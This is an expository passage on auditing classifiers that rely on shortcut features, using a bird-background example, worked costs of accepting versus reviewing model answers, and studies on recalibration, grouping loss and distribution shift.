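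Even a test that can detect every error in principle can produce a tiny statistic when the error is large. In one example, there are two equally common kinds of case, one always correct and one always wrong, and a model outputs 0.5 for both. With a similarity measure that scores the two kinds as 99% similar, the test statistic is only 0.00125, although the excess squared loss is 0.25. A representation that mostly encodes the background and contains little information about the bird could have the same effect. Landbirds and waterbirds over water would look almost identical to the test, so their errors would nearly cancel.

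### Accepting or reviewing an answer

Suppose accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a review, which always finds the right answer, has a loss of 0.10. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being correct has an expected loss of 1 − p, so accepting is best when p is at least 0.90. The shortcut model has a confidence of 0.95 in every answer, so a user who applies this rule to the model's confidence reviews nothing.

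On the original mix, the rule has an average loss of 0.05 per case, half that of reviewing everything. When S and C agree in only half of cases, its loss rises to 0.50, five times that of reviewing everything. The rule stops being worthwhile when agreement falls from 95% to 90%. Even if most cases resemble the audit data, reviewing everything has a lower average loss if more than one case in nine comes from the new region, where the correlation is broken.

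A second source of information about the bird reduces the damage. The table assumes that a user accepts the model's answer unless the second source disagrees. The crude bird detector and the generative classifier are as accurate as in the earlier calculations.

| Policy | Cost per case, 95% agreement | 90% agreement | 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
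| Review everything | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Review when the crude detector disagrees | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.150 |
| Review when the generative classifier disagrees | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.144 |

Both second sources save money on the original mix and limit the loss after the shift, although reviewing everything then costs even less. These calculations assume that the second source is as accurate in the new region as before. If the detector also relies on the background, it will make errors more often too.

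The same approach can tell a developer whether recalibration is worth trying. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) define *regret* as the extra cost of acting on a model's probabilities instead of the true ones. They separate the regret due to miscalibration from the regret that remains in a calibrated model because of grouping loss. Someone who knew which of the shortcut model's answers were wrong would review only those, at an average cost of 0.005 a case on the original mix. The regret of accepting everything is therefore 0.045, and recalibration can't reduce it because the model is already calibrated. In the new region, the regret is 0.45. Recalibrating there would lower the confidence to 0.5, so the user would review everything and the regret would fall to 0.05. Where grouping loss dominates, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* recommends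 training beyond recalibration and suggests multicalibration as a more efficient alternative to fine-tuning. Multicalibration would help the shortcut model only if its auditors could use information about the bird.

Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, apply this idea to individual decisions. They estimate grouping loss and the excess cost of decisions locally, which lets them identify subgroups where a model is systematically overconfident or underconfident. Language models had substantial grouping loss on question answering, though larger and instruction-tuned models had less. The researchers then sent the answers with high estimated excess cost to a stronger model, and report higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. The stronger model acts as the reviewer, so the benefit again depends on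 the estimates identifying the right answers to send.

Dey and colleagues report an acceptance rule that failed after a shift. A small Qwen model answered 598 mathematics problems that were harder than the ones used for fitting. With a review cost of 0.10 per problem, accepting answers based on the model's original confidence had an average cost of 0.147. Recalibrating that confidence on easier problems reduced the average to between 0.127 and 0.144. They also had the same model judge in a second pass whether each answer was true, and recalibrated that judgement on the easier problems, which gave an average of 0.115. All three methods were worse than reviewing everything. With a review cost of 0.25, the second pass was better than reviewing everything, with an average cost of 0.191. It added about 0.4% to the computing time.

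A small change in confidence can change many decisions when scores lie near the acceptance threshold. In another of their experiments, with a review cost of 0.10, recalibration lowered a model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516. This put every answer below the 0.90 threshold, so the share accepted fell from 73% to zero. A lower squared loss does not guarantee better decisions, so a designer who audits a score used to accept answers should also calculate the cost of the resulting decisions.

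### What a passed same-representation audit licenses

A passed same-representation audit is evidence only about the population that supplied the audit data and the groups that can be computed from the representation and the score. It suggests that no such group large enough to test has an average error above the tolerance, though the search may have missed one.

If a classifier passes an audit with a rich set of auditors and a good search, its last layer makes nearly the best use of the representation, so refitting that layer on data with the same mix of cases would gain little. For that mix, accepting answers above the threshold is also close to the best policy based on the representation alone. Both conclusions hold in a new population if cases with the same representation have the same average outcome there as in the audit, though small errors can grow if the new population has many more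 cases of a kind that was rare in the audit.

Passing the audit does not support claims about individual answers, groups whose members have the same representation as cases outside the group, or populations where the correlation has changed. In such a population, a classifier that passed can still be 50% accurate on answers it gives with 0.95 confidence.

Relying on such an audit is most justified when the correlation has a stable cause, the user cares mainly about average cost, and labels from deployment arrive quickly. On its original mix, the shortcut model saves half the cost of reviewing everything, and no predictor that uses only S could do better. If the shift never happens, avoiding the shortcut would give up that saving for no benefit. A designer who thinks the chance of a complete break is well under one in nine could reasonably accept the risk, provided that someone checks for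 a break.

Detecting a complete break takes few labels. If a reviewer labels ten random deployment cases and raises an alarm when the model gets three or more wrong, the alarm goes off 94.5% of the time when S and C agree in only half of cases, and 1.2% of the time when they still agree in 95%. Detecting a fall to 90% agreement, where accepting everything stops being worthwhile, takes about 220 labelled cases. Either check provides evidence about the new population, which a same-representation audit on the old data cannot do, however large it is.

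The case is also stronger if a probe on balanced data shows that the representation identifies the causal feature more reliably than the shortcut does. Suppose the representation identifies the bird correctly 99% of the time whatever the background, and the last layer combines this information with S optimally for the original mix. When the representation indicates a waterbird and the background is water, the model outputs 0.9995. In the new region, 99% of such photographs show waterbirds, so the model is slightly overconfident but almost always right. Together, the probe result and a passed audit are good evidence that this model will also do well after the correlation breaks.

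Average loss is a poor measure of a classifier when the group it fails on contains the people who most need a correct answer. Clinicians insert a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the patients who have the condition but no drain include those not yet diagnosed. A classifier that relies on the drain could have a low average loss on a hospital's records and still miss most of the patients whose treatment its answer would change.
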